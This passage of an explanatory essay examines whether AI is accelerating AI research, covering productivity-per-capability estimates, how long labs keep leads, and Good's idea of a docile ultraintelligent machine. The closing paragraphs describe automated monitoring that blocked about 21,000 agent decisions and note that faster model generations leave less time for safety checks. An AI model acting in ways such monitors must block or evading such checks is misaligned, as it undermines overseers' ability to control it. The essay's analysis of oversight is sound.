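2. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes a gain of about 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency.
3. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent, or progress slows.

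Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI had no effect on productivity at the start of this period and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

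They therefore concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it was strengthening. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and the effect of the latest point is what matters for the future.

The polls that METR collected allow a rough update. The estimate of 12 was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent per point, productivity doubles every five points, so if the newest model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the staff's estimates would put Anthropic above the threshold of 15 per cent. If it scored eight points above, the gain would again be only 9 per cent per point.

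Staff estimates are probably too high to use in this way, and researchers' time is only one input to research. The line may also have moved. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort now grows ninefold a year while efficiency still triples, each doubling of effort produces half as much progress as in the original calculation, and a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by about 30 per cent. If efficiency is also growing faster, the required increase is smaller.

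METR did not find evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. This finding is important but not decisive, because a temporary spurt can at first look like sustained acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI improves only one of two processes that training requires. Progress would be rapid until that process cost almost nothing, and then the other process would become the bottleneck.

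Cotra described the alternative in the subtitle of her post, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive, as she says, because it extends one year of data from one company, where AI mostly helped people rather than worked alone. But even Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and a government that waited for certainty might have very little time left to act.

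### Whether the gains stay in one place

So far no laboratory has kept a lead for long. By Epoch AI's count, first place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four months, according to a May 2026 finding by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

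Both figures support Hanson's expectation that improvements would spread. They are strong evidence that a laboratory can lose its lead in AI, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research, because they mostly describe a time when it did not. In February 2026, four months before the count ended, Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research.

Changes in rank also don't measure how far ahead the leader is. A lead can change hands every seven weeks because several companies take turns being slightly better. If one of them then began to improve three times as fast as the others, the record of earlier changes would be the same.

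The open models' lag is measured in time, so Bostrom's reasoning about lead times applies to it. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays at four months, open models will be behind by as much progress as used to take eight months.

The index also ranks only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any it had released, and it had finished training one of them in July, more than three months before METR's report. A company could therefore fall to second place in the index while its researchers used a better model than the new leader. Mowshowitz observes that with the public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but the internal models made that argument much harder to maintain.

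Anthropic's redactions are also evidence about whether improvements spread between laboratories. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended withholding the causes of the speed-up partly on the ground that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He evidently thinks that rivals could use the methods if they knew them. So Hanson may be right that improvements to one AI system would help others, but a laboratory could still pull ahead while it kept them secret.

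Rivals may not need to copy anything if they run similar loops of their own. If OpenAI and Anthropic both progress twice as fast, they may keep overtaking each other as before. One laboratory can break away only if its loop is much stronger than the others' or starts accelerating so early that they cannot catch up. Evaluators with access to several companies could look for a breakaway by comparing when each company finished training a model of a given ability, rather than comparing release dates.

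### "AI building AI" and Good's first machine

Raj reported Anthropic's automation figures under the headline *AI is now building AI*, which would have suited Good's argument. The company itself used the plural in a statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which said that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves".

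The word "AI" in such phrases names a kind of thing without specifying how many there are, like "steel" in "steel makes better steelworks". "Claude" is similar, since the name covers a series of models and tens of thousands of copies. When Claude is said to lead a quarter of the research, the figure describes many agents and the people who supervise them, though a reader may imagine one tireless scientist.

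"Itself" and "themselves" can mislead in another way, because a laboratory's model usually helps people train a new model and does not change in the process. Good also described a succession of machines, and Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without people.

The largest difference from Good's account is that nobody can identify a first ultraintelligent machine. Claude was already speeding up research when it was better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and its share of the work rose month by month. This resembles the close partnership between people and computers that Good expected before the ultraintelligent machine.

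Good's condition that the machine be docile would have to apply to a series of models rather than a single machine. Every model that helps build the next one has to be safe enough for that job, and Rodriguez points out that faster generations leave less time to check each model.

Much of the checking is already automatic. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.
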